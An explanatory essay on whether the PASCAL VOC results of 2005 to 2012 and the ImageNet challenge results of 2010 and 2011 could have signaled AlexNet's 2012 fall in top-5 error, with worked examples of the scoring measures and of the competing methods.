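# Before AlexNet: whether earlier trends signaled the 2012 fall in ImageNet error

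## The 2012 result and what would count as a warning

AlexNet is a neural network that recognizes objects in photographs. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton built it at the University of Toronto and, as team SuperVision, won the ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge (ILSVRC) with it in autumn 2012. Entrants in this annual contest, which began in 2010, wrote programs to sort photographs into 1,000 categories. The main measure was top-5 error, the share of test photographs whose correct label was not among a program's five guesses. In the results ImageNet (2012) published, AlexNet had an error of 16.4% when trained only on the supplied images and 15.3% when trained on additional ones too. The runner-up, a University of Tokyo team that entered as ISI, had an error of 26.2%.

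The test set held 100,000 photographs, so AlexNet missed about 16,400 of them and ISI's program about 26,200. The next three teams had error rates of 27.0%, 27.1% and 29.6%. A lucky draw of test photographs cannot account for AlexNet's lead. In *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014) resampled the test set at least 20,000 times. Their 99.9% confidence intervals were 16.0% to 16.8% for AlexNet's error and 25.7% to 26.7% for ISI's.

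Russakovsky and colleagues, several of whom ran the contest, call 2012 its turning point: most entrants used networks like AlexNet in 2013, and all the leading ones did in 2014. People still ask whether anyone could have foreseen this, partly because the evidence seems to support either answer. There is no sign of a ten-point drop in the other teams' 2012 scores. Yet neural networks were decades old by then, graphics processors had been getting faster for years, and the training images had been available since 2010. The records are unusually good. The organizers dated their announcements and published the scores with the teams' own descriptions of their methods, so readers can check what an outside observer could have known, and when.

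### How the two contests worked

For ILSVRC 2012 the organizers gave every team the same 1.28 million labeled training photographs, between 732 and 1,300 for each category, and 50,000 more labeled ones for checking progress (the validation set). They then released 100,000 test photographs without labels, and each team submitted its program's guesses. The photographs came from Flickr and other search engines, and workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, checked the labels. Many categories are narrow, and the 2012 list includes 120 breeds of dog. The organizers changed 321 of the 1,000 categories in 2011 and another 90 in 2012, so the tests differed from year to year. Russakovsky and colleagues still treat the scores as comparable because the scale of the data stayed about the same.

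PASCAL VOC (Visual Object Classes), the contest on which ILSVRC was modeled, ran from 2005 to 2012 and was much smaller. In its later years it had 20 everyday categories, such as cat, bus and potted plant, and in 2012 it offered 11,540 labeled photographs for training and validation. A photograph could contain objects of several categories, and the annotators marked all of them. As Everingham, Eslami and colleagues explain in *The Pascal Visual Object Classes Challenge*, the organizers scored the contest as 20 separate yes-or-no problems, such as whether a photograph contained a cat. For each problem, a program gave every test photograph a confidence, a number that was supposed to be higher if the object was present. The contest also had a detection task, in which the program had to draw a box around each object. A box counted as correct if its overlap with the true box exceeded half the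 area the two boxes covered together.

*The PASCAL Visual Object Classes Challenge 2012 (VOC2012) Development Kit* (Everingham and Winn, 2012) lists ImageNet's contest as one of the five main tasks of that year's PASCAL challenge. Anyone who followed one contest would have known of the other.

### How the scores are computed

ILSVRC allowed five guesses because its organizers could afford to label only one object per photograph. A photograph labeled "strawberry" may also show an apple, and a program cannot tell which of the two the organizers labeled. Top-1 error counts only the first guess. The table shows an invented test of four photographs with real ILSVRC category names.

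| Correct label | The program's guesses, most confident first | First guess right? | Label among the five? |
|---|---|---|---|
| strawberry | Granny Smith, strawberry, fig, pomegranate, custard apple | no | yes |
| Siberian husky | Siberian husky, Eskimo dog, timber wolf, dogsled, Norwegian elkhound | yes | yes |
| teapot | coffeepot, pitcher, teapot, cup, vase | no | yes |
| container ship | dock, drilling platform, submarine, fireboat, pier | no | no |

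The first guess is wrong for three of the four photographs, so top-1 error is 75%. The label is missing from the five guesses for one of the four, so top-5 error is 25%. Let d(i, j) be 0 if guess j for photograph i matches the label and 1 otherwise. Top-5 error is then (1/N) Σᵢ minⱼ d(i, j), where N is the number of photographs and j runs from 1 to 5.

The two measures also differ widely for real systems. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) reported in its abstract a top-1 error of 39.7% and a top-5 error of 18.9% on the 2010 contest's test photographs. A reader who confused the two could easily see a jump that never happened or miss a real one. The ILSVRC organizers found that both measures ranked the entrants in the same order, and from 2012 on they used only top-5 error.

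PASCAL's measure is mean average precision (mAP). For example, a program might rank five photographs by its confidence that they contain a cat, when only the first and third do. At each point in the list, recall is the share of all the cat photographs found so far, and precision is the share of the photographs so far that contain a cat. At the first photograph, recall is 1/2 and precision is 1. At the third, recall is 1 and precision is 2/3. Average precision is the area under the curve of precision against recall, which here is 1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 2/3, or 0.833.

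Now suppose the program ranks the same photographs for buses, and the ones that contain buses come second and third. Precision is 1/2 at the first bus and 2/3 at the second. PASCAL's rules smooth out such dips by using, at each level of recall, the highest precision reached at that level or any later one. Precision therefore counts as 2/3 throughout, and average precision is 0.667. The program's mAP is the mean over the two categories, 0.75.

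The organizers changed this calculation in 2010. Before then, they read the smoothed curve at only eleven points (recall of 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1) and averaged the readings. Under the older rule, the cat ranking above gets 0.848 and the mAP becomes 0.758. The same program's score differs by almost a point between the two rules, which affects comparisons of PASCAL results from before and after 2010. There is also no formula for converting a gain in mAP on 20 categories into a fall in top-5 error on 1,000.

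### Two ways to recognize an object

The programs that ranked just below AlexNet worked in stages, most of them designed by hand. The University of Oxford's team, which came third in 2012, described its entry as a conventional pipeline. Its program first measured small patches of several sizes all over the photograph, using simple color statistics and SIFT, a fixed recipe that records how strongly the brightness changes in each direction within a patch. It then condensed each type of measurement into a Fisher vector, a list of about 135,000 numbers. Finally, a linear classifier for each category multiplied every number by its own weight and added up the results. The sum should be high for photographs of that category and low for all others.

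PASCAL's entrants had long used a simpler encoding, which assigns each patch to the nearest "visual word" in a fixed vocabulary and counts how often each word occurs. According to Everingham and colleagues, the winner of PASCAL's 2012 classification task still started from this encoding.

In both versions, only the weights of the last stage depend on the labels. To improve, a team had to devise better measurements, a better encoding or a better way to combine different types of measurement. ISI, for instance, combined four types, and its best and worst 2012 entries differed by 0.8 points.

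AlexNet is a convolutional neural network that takes the raw color values of pixels as input. Krizhevsky and colleagues explained its parts in the slides for their talk at the contest's workshop. An artificial neuron multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results, and passes the sum through a simple function. The neurons are arranged in layers, each taking the outputs of the one before, and the last layer gives a probability for every label. In a convolutional layer, each neuron looks only at a small neighborhood, and all the neurons apply the same weights, as if a single small filter slid across the image. A filter of 3 by 3 pixels on a gray image therefore needs nine weights, whatever the image's size. The filters extract features, as SIFT does in the older pipeline, but nobody specifies them by hand.

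The network learns its weights by gradient descent. They begin as random numbers, so at first the network's probabilities are useless. For each small batch of training photographs, the program calculates how far the probabilities are from the correct labels, and whether slightly increasing each weight would make the error larger or smaller. It then moves every weight a little in the direction that reduces the error. The program can do this because the network is a differentiable function of its weights, which lets it calculate the effect of a small change in any weight, including those in the first layer. AlexNet has 60 million weights, and adjusting them over many passes through more than a million photographs takes an enormous number of multiplications.

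A graphics processor, or GPU, helps because most of these multiplications do not depend on each other. Chip makers designed GPUs to compute many pixels at once, and the same parallel units can compute many neurons at once. The Toronto team trained its network on two GPUs for about a week. On hardware ten times slower, one such run would have taken over two months, and a team needs many runs to find settings that work. A faster GPU lets researchers train larger networks, or try more of them, in the time they have, but it does not by itself make a network more accurate. Researchers also used GPUs for methods other than neural networks. In 2011, the University of Amsterdam's team used one to train a classifier on hand-designed features.

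### What a warning would have to show

A signal, for the present purpose, is information from before the result that should have raised a careful observer's probability of a large fall in ImageNet error. After the event almost anything can look like one. Three questions help to sort the candidates:

1. Was it public before the result?
2. Did it concern large-scale image recognition, or something more remote?
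3. What date and what size of improvement would it have supported?

It matters whether a warning was public, because the people best placed to foresee the result were those who produced it. Every team had the 50,000 labeled validation photographs and could measure its own error before submitting, so the Toronto team must have had a good idea of how well it would do. An outside observer had only papers, contest results and hardware specifications to go on.

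Evidence less directly related to ImageNet is weaker because it requires more assumptions. A low error on ImageNet's own test photographs would require almost none. A neural network's success on small images of handwritten digits would be evidence about ImageNet only if the method also worked on large color photographs and a thousand categories, which many researchers might reasonably have doubted. Faster GPUs would matter only if slow computation had been holding neural networks back.

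The question about date and size is the hardest to satisfy. A signal can give reason to expect that neural networks will improve, or will overtake hand-designed features at some point, without giving reason to expect an error near 16% rather than 24% by a certain year. Someone who predicted in 2008 that learned features would eventually win was right about the direction, but a half-point win in 2020 would have fit that prediction just as well.

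A signal can also be genuine and still leave the event unlikely. Suppose an observer in early 2012 gave a 5% chance to a winning error below 20%, then found evidence that was three times as likely to appear if such a fall was coming as if it was not. The odds would go from 1:19 to 3:19, a probability of about 14%. The observer should take the evidence seriously but still expect the winning error to be 20% or higher.

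### The cutoff date

According to the ImageNet (2012) contest page, the extended deadline for submissions was 30 September 2012 at 23:00 GMT. Accounts of AlexNet often give that day as the date of its victory, but the organizers did not send preliminary results to the participants until 8 October. They presented the results at a workshop in Florence on 12 October, where the SuperVision team also gave a talk, and released the full results on 13 October.

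The most sensible cutoff is 8 October, since from then on the teams knew the outcome and could talk about it. Moving it by a week would make no difference for most candidate signals, which are months or years older, but it would for PASCAL's 2012 scores. PASCAL's organizers discussed each year's results at a workshop, which in 2012 was the same meeting in Florence, so the scores probably came too late to warn anyone. The latest ImageNet scores available to an outsider were those of the previous contest, which ImageNet (2011) released in full on 26 October 2011. A forecaster who relied on ILSVRC alone therefore had two years of results and got no new ones for most of 2012.

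## PASCAL VOC results, 2005 to 2012

PASCAL VOC is the natural place to look for a trend because it had run seven times before AlexNet's result, while ImageNet's contest had run only twice. Its winning scores do not form a single series, since after 2005 the organizers added categories, replaced the photographs several times and changed how they scored entries. Twelve teams entered in 2005, as Everingham, Van Gool and colleagues (2005) reported in *Pascal Visual Object Classes Challenge Results*, and their programs had to recognize only motorbikes, bicycles, people and cars. The table draws on the retrospective by Everingham and colleagues and the yearly summary in PASCAL VOC's *The PASCAL Visual Object Classes Homepage*.

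| Year | Categories | Labeled photographs | Test photographs | Classification measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 4 | 1,578, test included | mostly from older public collections | area under the ROC curve |
| 2006 | 10 | 2,618, test included | new | area under the ROC curve |
| 2007 | 20 | 9,963, test included | new | average precision, eleven points |
| 2008 | 20 | 4,332 for training and validation | new | average precision, eleven points |
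| 2009 | 20 | 7,054 for training and validation | those of 2008 and new ones | average precision, eleven points |
| 2010 | 20 | 10,103 for training and validation | those of 2009 and new ones | average precision, all points |
| 2011 | 20 | 11,540 for training and validation | those of 2010 and new ones | average precision, all points |
| 2012 | 20 | 11,540 for training and validation | same as 2011 | average precision, all points |

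In 2007 the challenge changed its measure from the area under the ROC curve to average precision. The area under the ROC curve is the probability that a program ranks a random photograph containing the object above a random one without it. Suppose 10 of 1,000 test photographs contain cows, and a program ranks 90 cowless photographs first and then all ten cows. Each cow outranks 900 of the 990 cowless photographs, so the area is 0.91. Precision never exceeds 10 in 100, so average precision is only 0.10. An observer therefore could not tell from a fall in scores between 2006 and 2007 whether programs had become worse.

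Everingham and colleagues printed exact scores for 2012 and drew those of 2009 to 2011 as charts. Averaging the printed category scores gives these results for the final year:

| Task in 2012 | Best entry | Its mAP | Next entry's mAP | Best entry's highest category | Best entry's lowest category |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | National University of Singapore and partners | 82.2 | 74.3 | airplane, 97.3 | potted plant, 57.8 |
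| Detection | University of Amsterdam | 40.9 | 39.1 | airplane, 61.8 | chair, 17.4 |

### Scoring four years of entries on one test

Only the results from 2009 to 2012 can be compared fairly. The organizers kept the old test photographs and added new ones, so every later entrant also submitted answers for the 2009 photographs. Everingham and colleagues could therefore score all entries from those four years on the 2009 test, using the same rule for average precision.

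On this common test, the best classification score rose in all 20 categories between 2009 and 2012, although it fell temporarily in some. The best detection score rose in most categories, but the trend was weaker.

Better methods may not explain all of this. Teams had 64% more training photographs in 2012 than in 2009. Some photographs also stayed in the test from year to year, so teams could have learned from their earlier results on them. The organizers limited submissions to earlier years' tests for that reason. The change from 2011 to 2012 is easier to attribute to methods because the training and test photographs for these two tasks stayed the same.

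### What drove the gains

In 2007 the dominant classification method was to count the visual words in a photograph and pass the counts to a support vector machine, a classifier that separates the examples of a category from the rest by the widest possible gap. Many teams also counted the words separately in different regions of the photograph, which preserved some information about where things were.

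Later winners improved parts of this pipeline. In 2009, a team from NEC and the University of Illinois described each patch by several visual words instead of only the nearest one, which preserved more detail. The 2010 winner, from Singapore, combined visual words with the output of an object detector. Amsterdam's 2011 entry segmented the photograph in several ways to propose regions that might contain an object, then classified those regions. In 2012, the Singapore team divided categories into subcategories, such as different types of chair, and used a detector's confidence to decide which parts of the photograph belonged together. Much of the progress thus came from combining systems that teams had built for separate tasks.

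In detection, the standard method was the deformable part model of Pedro Felzenszwalb and colleagues. It starts from the histogram of oriented gradients, a hand-designed measurement much like SIFT, which the program computes in small cells across the photograph. A coarse "root" template covers the whole object, and finer templates cover parts of it, such as the wheels of a bicycle. The program tries the root template at every position and at many sizes. In simplified form, the score at position x is

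score(x) = R(x) + Σᵢ max_z [Pᵢ(z) − Dᵢ(z, x)],

where R(x) measures how well the root template fits, Pᵢ(z) measures how well part i fits at location z, and Dᵢ is a penalty that grows as the part moves away from its usual place relative to the root. A wheel can be slightly out of place without ruining the match. The program then adjusts the boxes, removes weaker boxes that overlap stronger ones, and rescores the rest using what it has detected elsewhere in the photograph. It learns the templates from labeled examples, but researchers chose the measurements underneath.

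Teams led by Felzenszwalb were joint winners in 2008 and 2009 and released their code. The 2010 winner, from the Chinese Academy of Sciences, added another texture measurement and more information about context. Oxford's 2012 entry used additional features to rescore the 100 best candidate boxes from a part model. Amsterdam, which won that year, used segmentations to propose boxes, as in the 2011 classification entry, instead of searching every position. The smaller number of candidates left time for features that took more computation.

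### Had progress stalled?

Singapore's 2012 classification program beat the best 2011 results in 19 of the 20 categories, falling short only on potted plants. It used the same data as the year before. For classification, this is evidence against the claim, sometimes made, that progress on PASCAL had stalled by 2010 to 2012.

Combining existing methods could also still improve results. Everingham and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the confidence scores from all the 2012 classification entries. They trained it on half of the test photographs and scored it on the other half, then swapped the halves. The combination beat the best single program in 17 of 20 categories and by 3.6 points on average, with a 13-point gain on potted plants. No team could have submitted this result, because the training required test labels that entrants didn't have, but it shows that the programs were making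 different mistakes.

The claim fits detection better, though it is still too strong. The organizers listed steady improvement in all three main tasks among the contest's successes (the third was segmentation, labeling every pixel). But the detection trend was the weaker one, and *Detection datasets results*, a web page of published scores, lists 40.6 on the 2011 data for a Fisher-vector method presented in 2014, about the same as Amsterdam's 40.9 in 2012. One later paper is thin evidence for a plateau, and no observer in 2012 could have seen it, but it suggests that gains from hand-designed features had become hard to find.

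Small differences between detection entries are also hard to interpret. In *Assessing the Significance of Performance Differences on the PASCAL VOC Challenges*, Everingham, Eslami and colleagues (2013) used a bootstrap to test whether one program's lead over another was real. They repeatedly drew a new test set at random from the old one, with some photographs repeated and others left out, and calculated the difference between the two programs' scores each time. They counted a lead as real if the middle 95% of the differences did not include zero.

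Singapore's lead in classification passed this test in every category except potted plants. In detection, two programs often shared first place. For example, Oxford's bicycle detector scored 54.5, with an interval of 51.7 to 57.3, and the University of Missouri's scored 53.6. A one-year gain of a point or two in a single category could easily be luck. The mean over 20 categories is less noisy, but a single year's detection results would still have been weak evidence of a new trend.

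### What had and had not improved

Everingham and colleagues compared the mistakes of the three best detection programs of 2009 with those of the three best in 2012. For each category, they took as many of a program's most confident boxes as there were objects of that category in the test photographs. They then sorted the wrong boxes by cause: poor placement, confusion with a similar category (such as a cow mistaken for a horse), confusion with a dissimilar category, or a box on the background. Confusion between categories generally fell, but the share of boxes on background rose, so the programs had become better at telling objects apart but not at rejecting background.

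Object size also remained a problem. On average precision adjusted for how common a category is, the best score among the three leading programs rose from 0.06 in 2009 to 0.23 in 2012 for small boats, but only from 0.12 to 0.13 for medium-sized chairs. In classification, all 73 programs submitted since 2009 missed certain photographs of airplanes, horses and bicycles. Many of the objects in those photographs were small, partly hidden or cut off by the edge.

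People appear in over a third of the training photographs, so a program that ranked photographs at random would already get a fairly high average precision for them. The same correction moved people from second to thirteenth place among the 20 categories in classification, and from tenth to eighteenth in detection. Although researchers had put special effort into detecting people, the best programs detected them only slightly better than chairs and potted plants.

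### Neural networks and a small training set

None of the winning methods that Everingham and colleagues describe for 2008 to 2012 is a neural network. None of the publications they list for the 2012 entrants is plainly about one either. They do not describe every earlier entry, so a network may have competed and lost. Either way, an outsider following the contest would have seen no sign that networks were catching up.

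This absence is little evidence of what a large network could do with enough data. AlexNet had 60 million weights, which would have been about 5,200 for each of PASCAL's training photographs, compared with 47 for each of ImageNet's. With so few examples, a network can fit the training photographs almost perfectly by relying on accidental details, and then fail on new ones. Some categories were especially small, with only 303 of the photographs containing a cow and 325 a sheep.

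The number of weights per photograph is a crude guide, because a linear classifier on one of Oxford's Fisher vectors also has far more weights per category than PASCAL had photographs. But a network has to learn its features from those photographs as well.

PASCAL's photographs may also have been less suitable. According to ImageNet, an object in the 2012 data filled an average of 24% of the photograph in PASCAL and 36% in ILSVRC. In the ILSVRC task that also required a box around the object, AlexNet beat Oxford's program in 825 of 1,000 categories but had no consistent lead on the 239 categories whose objects were hardest to locate.

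PASCAL offered a way around the shortage of data through a separate competition, in which teams could train on anything except the test photographs. A team could have trained a network on ImageNet and then adapted it to PASCAL, as researchers began to do in 2013. In 2012 the competition received no detection entries and only one classification entry. That entry had an mAP of 63.5, almost 19 points below Singapore's, which used only the supplied photographs, so nobody would have guessed from the result how much outside data could help.

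### What a plateau can tell an observer

Even a clear plateau in the detection scores would have been a weak warning of the 2012 fall in ImageNet error. A plateau suggests that people have tried the obvious improvements to existing methods and are gaining less from each new one. An observer might reasonably conclude that further large gains would need a different method, but the scores would not show whether anyone had such a method or how soon one would arrive.

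The incentives of a contest make this worse. Everingham and colleagues considered loss of diversity the biggest risk of running one, because a sensible entrant makes a small improvement to last year's winner. A new approach may lose to mature ones for several years, and researchers may abandon it before it has time to develop. The leading scores then reflect the approach that most teams are refining, and the alternative that will eventually beat it may not appear in the results.

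Some apparent plateaus also result from the scale. If each year's winner closes a tenth of the remaining distance to a perfect score, it gains 5 points when the previous best is 50 but only 1.8 when it is 82. The gains in points shrink even though the rate of improvement has not changed. This applies to classification, where airplanes were already at 97.3, but it could hardly explain slow progress in detection, where the best mean was still near 41.

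Many plateaus end without a jump. Progress may resume in small steps, as it did in those PASCAL categories where the best classification score dipped and then recovered with the same family of methods. Researchers may lose interest, or the remaining errors may come from photographs that are ambiguous even to people. If 10 out of 100 contests whose scores level off saw a large jump within the next three years, an observer who knew only this would give a jump about a 10% chance and could not predict its size or year.

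PASCAL's classification results through 2011 showed hand-designed features still improving each year. ImageNet's main task was also classification, so these results would, if anything, have supported an incorrect forecast that ImageNet error would again fall modestly in 2012 and that a program using such features would win.

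## The ImageNet challenges of 2010 and 2011

ImageNet's own contest is more direct evidence than PASCAL because its scores need no conversion from another scale, but its history is short. *Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge 2010* (Berg, Li and Deng, 2010) reports more than 150 registrations for the first contest but 35 submissions, from 11 teams. Four teams entered in 2011. The table gives each team's best top-5 error, taken from ImageNet's published results for 2010 and from Russakovsky and colleagues for 2011.

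| Team | 2010 | 2011 | Method in the team's first year |
|---|---|---|---|
| NEC, Illinois and Rutgers | 28.2% | – | shape and texture features in two encodings |
| Xerox Research Centre Europe (XRCE) | 33.6% | 25.8% | Fisher vectors |
| University of Tokyo | 44.6% | 36.0% | six types of hand-designed features |
| UC Irvine | 46.6% | – | visual words from SIFT and color |
| MIT ("hminmax") | 54.4% | – | several types of features combined |
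| Nanyang Technological University | 58.3% | – | SIFT features with learned weights |
| Grenoble informatics laboratory (LIG) | 60.7% | – | comparison with the most similar training photographs |
| IBM and Georgia Tech | 70.1% | – | comparison with the most similar training photographs |
| National Institute of Informatics, Tokyo | 74.2% | 50.5% | color and texture features |
| SRI International | 75.1% | – | linear model on visual words |
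| Harbin Institute of Technology | 98.8% | – | SIFT and a second shape feature |
| University of Amsterdam and Trento | – | 31.0% | visual words from color SIFT |

Russakovsky and colleagues give Harbin's error as 78.7%, but the results page lists that score for the National Institute of Informatics' second entry, so someone probably copied the wrong line. Harbin's program did little better than five random guesses, which would all be wrong 99.5% of the time. Every other team beat the organizers' baseline error of 80%.

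The winner led the runner-up by 5.4 percentage points in 2010 and by 5.2 in 2011, so a large gap between first and second place was normal in this contest before AlexNet.

### How NEC's program won in 2010

*Large-scale Image Classification* (Lin, Lv and colleagues, 2011) presented the winning system as a combination of existing methods. The team's contribution was to make these methods fast enough for 1.2 million photographs.

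The program first reduced large photographs to at most 500 pixels a side. It measured the shape and texture of small square patches of three sizes all over each photograph, using the histogram of oriented gradients for shape and local binary patterns for texture. (A local binary pattern records which of a pixel's neighbors are brighter than it.) It then compared each patch with a codebook, a list of several thousand typical patches, and encoded the patch in one of two ways.

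Local coordinate coding approximates a patch z with a weighted sum of the 20 closest codebook entries. It chooses the weights α that minimize ‖z − Bα‖², where the columns of B are those 20 entries and the weights must add up to 1. All other entries get a weight of zero. Super-vector coding uses only the closest entry b, but it also records the difference z − b. Both methods keep information that a simple count of visual words discards.

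The program then pooled the codes over the whole photograph and over regions of it, producing a vector of 81,920 to 262,144 numbers. A linear support vector machine for each category computed a score from this vector.

Training these classifiers was the hard part. In their contest slides, *ImageNet classification*, Lin, Lv and colleagues (2010) assumed that training on PASCAL's photographs took one hour. ImageNet had about 120 times as many photographs and 50 times as many categories, so training on it would take 6,000 hours, or 250 days. The team tried a standard program on a simplified set of features, but it had produced nothing useful after two weeks.

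The team instead used stochastic gradient descent, which handles one photograph at a time. The photograph's vector is x, and y is +1 if the photograph belongs to the category and −1 if not. If the classifier gets the photograph wrong, or right by too small a margin, the program updates the weights w to (1 − λη)w + ηyx, where η sets the size of the step and λ keeps the weights small. Otherwise the program only shrinks the weights slightly. The final classifier uses the average of the weights over all the steps, which smooths out the jumps that single photographs cause. Five passes through the data were enough, and 12 computers trained the classifiers for all six sets of features within a week.

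The best of the six sets of features had an error of about 35% alone, and combining all six reduced this to 28.2%. NEC's entry with only one of the two encodings had an error of 34.6%, a percentage point worse than XRCE's program. As on PASCAL, a team could win by combining existing methods.

### How XRCE's Fisher vectors worked

XRCE came second in 2010 and won in 2011. Sánchez, Perronnin and Mensink (2010), in *Improved Fisher Vector for Large Scale Image Classification*, described the 2010 entry, which built a Fisher vector in five steps:

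1. The program measures patches all over the photograph with SIFT and reduces each measurement to 64 numbers. It does the same with color, as a separate type of measurement.
2. Before this, it has fitted a mixture of 256 bell-shaped clusters to a million patches from many photographs. Each cluster has a mean and a spread, and together they describe what patches usually look like.
3. For each patch in the new photograph, it calculates the probability that the patch belongs to each cluster.
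4. It then records how the photograph's patches differ from each cluster's mean and from its usual spread.
5. It does this for eight regions of the photograph, joins the results and rescales them. One rescaling prevents a few large numbers from dominating, and another reduces the effect of how much plain background the photograph contains.

For cluster k, with weight w_k, mean μ_k and standard deviation σ_k, the part of the vector that concerns the mean is

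g_k = (1 / (T√w_k)) Σₜ γₜ(k) (xₜ − μ_k) / σ_k,

where T is the number of patches, xₜ is patch t and γₜ(k) is the probability from step 3. This is, apart from scaling, the direction in which the cluster's mean would have to move to fit this photograph better.

Suppose there is only one cluster, with a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 2, and each patch is a single number. A photograph with patches 10, 12 and 14 gives g = (0 + 1 + 2)/3 = 1, and one with patches 6, 8 and 10 gives −1. Counting visual words would give 3 for both photographs, since all the patches belong to the same cluster, but their Fisher vectors differ.

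The extra information makes the vector much longer than a count of visual words. It has 64 numbers for the mean and 64 for the spread for each of 256 clusters in each of eight regions, or 2 × 64 × 256 × 8 = 262,144 entries. A count with the same clusters and regions would have 2,048. Each Fisher vector takes about a megabyte, so the vectors for all of ImageNet's training, validation and test photographs took 1.4 terabytes for each type of measurement, far more than the 32 gigabytes of memory in XRCE's computer.

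Accuracy fell quickly when the vectors were shortened, even at a quarter of the length, so the team compressed them instead. Russakovsky and colleagues name product quantization as the technique for the 2011 entry. It cuts a vector into short segments and replaces each one with the closest match from a list of standard segments. If a segment has 16 numbers of four bytes each and the list has 256 entries, a single byte identifying the match replaces 64 bytes.

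At that rate, 1.4 terabytes become about 20 gigabytes, which fits in memory. The classifier cannot learn from the compressed vectors directly, so the program reconstructs an approximation of one full-length vector at a time and updates the weights after each. Training on the SIFT measurements took 93 hours on one computer.

XRCE's program, which used Fisher vectors, came ninth in the 2010 PASCAL classification task, with an mAP of 61.2 against the winner's 73.8. It came second on ImageNet with essentially the same settings. Linear classifiers cope easily with more data, an advantage that mattered more on ImageNet. When XRCE added a million photographs from Flickr groups to its PASCAL training data, its mAP rose to 68.3. Someone comparing the two contests could have learned that a method's rank on ten thousand photographs was a poor guide to its rank on a million.

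By mid-2011 the method also led on ImageNet. Sánchez and Perronnin (2011), in *High-Dimensional Signature Compression for Large-Scale Image Classification*, reported a top-5 accuracy of 74.3% on the 2010 test. Their error of 25.7% was 2.5 percentage points lower than NEC's on the same photographs.

### Large improvements by single teams

The following table traces the teams that entered more than once, along with Oxford, which entered only in 2012.

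| Team | 2010 | 2011 | 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| XRCE (with INRIA in 2012) | 33.6% | 25.8% | 27.1% |
| University of Tokyo | 44.6% | 36.0% | 26.2% |
| National Institute of Informatics | 74.2% | 50.5% | – |
| University of Amsterdam | – | 31.0% | 29.6% |
| University of Oxford | – | – | 27.0% |
| Best entry using only the supplied images | 28.2% | 25.8% | 16.4% |

Tokyo's error fell by 8.6 points in 2011 and by 9.8 in 2012. The second drop is larger than the 9.4 points by which AlexNet beat the best score of 2011. Judged only by the size of a one-year drop, AlexNet would not stand out from the other teams.

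Tokyo's two years of rapid progress brought its error down to 26.2%, slightly worse than XRCE's 2011 result. Its 2010 entry combined visual words with several other hand-designed features, and by 2012 it had adopted Fisher vectors, so it was largely catching up with a published method. XRCE's 7.8-point fall in error in 2011 was also mostly catching up. The first 5.4 points brought it level with NEC's 2010 score, and only the last 2.4 lowered the record.

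The histories showed that ten-point falls were possible for a single team, but this is weak evidence that the best score could fall as much, because a team that is far behind can improve quickly by copying the leader. A new method can also produce a large gain on a test that few people have tried. For example, Sánchez and Perronnin reported a top-1 accuracy of 16.7%, 2.6 times the previous best, on a version of ImageNet with about 10,000 categories.

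In 2012, three teams using hand-designed features, Tokyo, Oxford and XRCE, all encoded them with Fisher vectors and had error rates between 26.2% and 27.1%. Their similar scores suggest that Fisher vectors were approaching a limit, at least with the features and computers they had. Amsterdam, which also used hand-designed features, had an error rate of 29.6% and described its entry in ImageNet's 2012 results as an extension of the previous winner's coding method.

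Increasing scale could still reduce error. XRCE submitted one 2012 entry that used vectors of about 64,000 numbers and another that used about a million numbers in total. Their errors were 33.4% and 27.1%, respectively, although the second entry also combined SIFT and color differently.

Nobody could have used the convergence to predict the 2012 fall in error, because it appeared only in the results that also included AlexNet's score. In 2011 the four teams had error rates of 25.8%, 31.0%, 36.0% and 50.5%, which suggested a young contest in which the trailing teams could still improve a lot.

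### A forecast from two points

An observer at the end of 2011 could have extrapolated from the two winning scores. The best error had fallen by 2.4 points, from 28.2% to 25.8%, so another fall of the same size would give 23.4% for 2012. The same proportional fall would give 25.8 × 25.8/28.2, or 23.6%. AI Impacts, a research group, later measured AlexNet's improvement against the same two years.

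The line's uncertainty can't be estimated from only two points. Forecasters normally divide the sum of the squared distances from the line by the number of points minus two, but any two points lie exactly on a line, so the result here is 0/0. The test sets were so large that chance in the choice of photographs accounts for only a few tenths of a percentage point, but this doesn't measure how regular progress is from year to year.

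Two results are too few to show how much scores vary around the trend, so the forecaster has to assume a figure. Suppose each year's best score varies randomly around a steady trend with standard deviation σ. The forecast is twice the 2011 score minus the 2010 score, and the 2012 score also varies, so the forecast error has a standard deviation of √(4 + 1 + 1) × σ, or about 2.4σ. If the variation is normally distributed and σ is 1 point, the 95% range for 2012 is 18.6% to 28.2%, and the chance of a score of 16.4% or lower is about 1 in 500. If σ is 2 points, the range is 13.8% to 33.0% and the chance is about 1 in 13.

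The line also joins results from different teams. NEC did not enter in 2011, and if XRCE had not entered either, the lowest error would have been Amsterdam's 31.0% and the trend would have been upward. With four entrants, the yearly record depended heavily on who took part.

The organizers also replaced 321 categories in 2011, including some, such as "New Zealand beach," that would be hard to put a box around. If the new categories were on average 7.5 points easier than those they replaced, the change alone would have produced the 2.4-point fall. Differences of that size between categories were common. NEC's program, for example, found the right label for 99.3% of odometers but only 14.0% of China trees.

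Sánchez and Perronnin's result partly answers this objection, since it shows a similar improvement on the 2010 photographs. It does not answer the objection for 2012, when the 90 new categories were dog breeds. Berg and colleagues reported that dogs were among the hardest groups in 2010, with an average error of 62% over all submissions.

The 2012 test may well have been harder as a result. XRCE's improved training lowered its error on the validation photographs by about 2%, yet its contest score was 1.3 points worse than in 2011. Amsterdam reported an error about 8% lower than its previous system's on the validation photographs, but its contest error fell by less than 5%. Other changes to the entries may explain part of these differences. Still, extending the line to 23.4% assumed that the test stayed equally difficult, which was probably wrong.

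### Whether any neural networks took part

None of the descriptions of the 2010 entries mentions a convolutional network. Only Harbin's mentions a neural network, which was used only to shorten the lists of SIFT and other hand-designed measurements before a different classifier was applied. Harbin's score was so close to chance that it probably resulted from a mistake in the program, so it provides almost no evidence about neural networks.

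The record for 2011 is less complete because ImageNet's contest page names the winners but does not describe every entry. XRCE and Amsterdam used hand-designed features. Tokyo used them in both 2010 and 2012, so it probably did not enter a convolutional network in 2011. The National Institute of Informatics scored too poorly for its method to have attracted much attention. Russakovsky and colleagues say that large deep networks first appeared in the contest in 2012.

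The name of MIT's 2010 entry, "Hminmax", resembles HMAX, a model of the brain's visual system in which layers that match templates alternate with layers that keep only the strongest responses nearby. Convolutional networks have a similar structure. The entry had an error of 54.4%, almost twice NEC's, and an observer might have concluded that layered models inspired by biology did not work on ImageNet.

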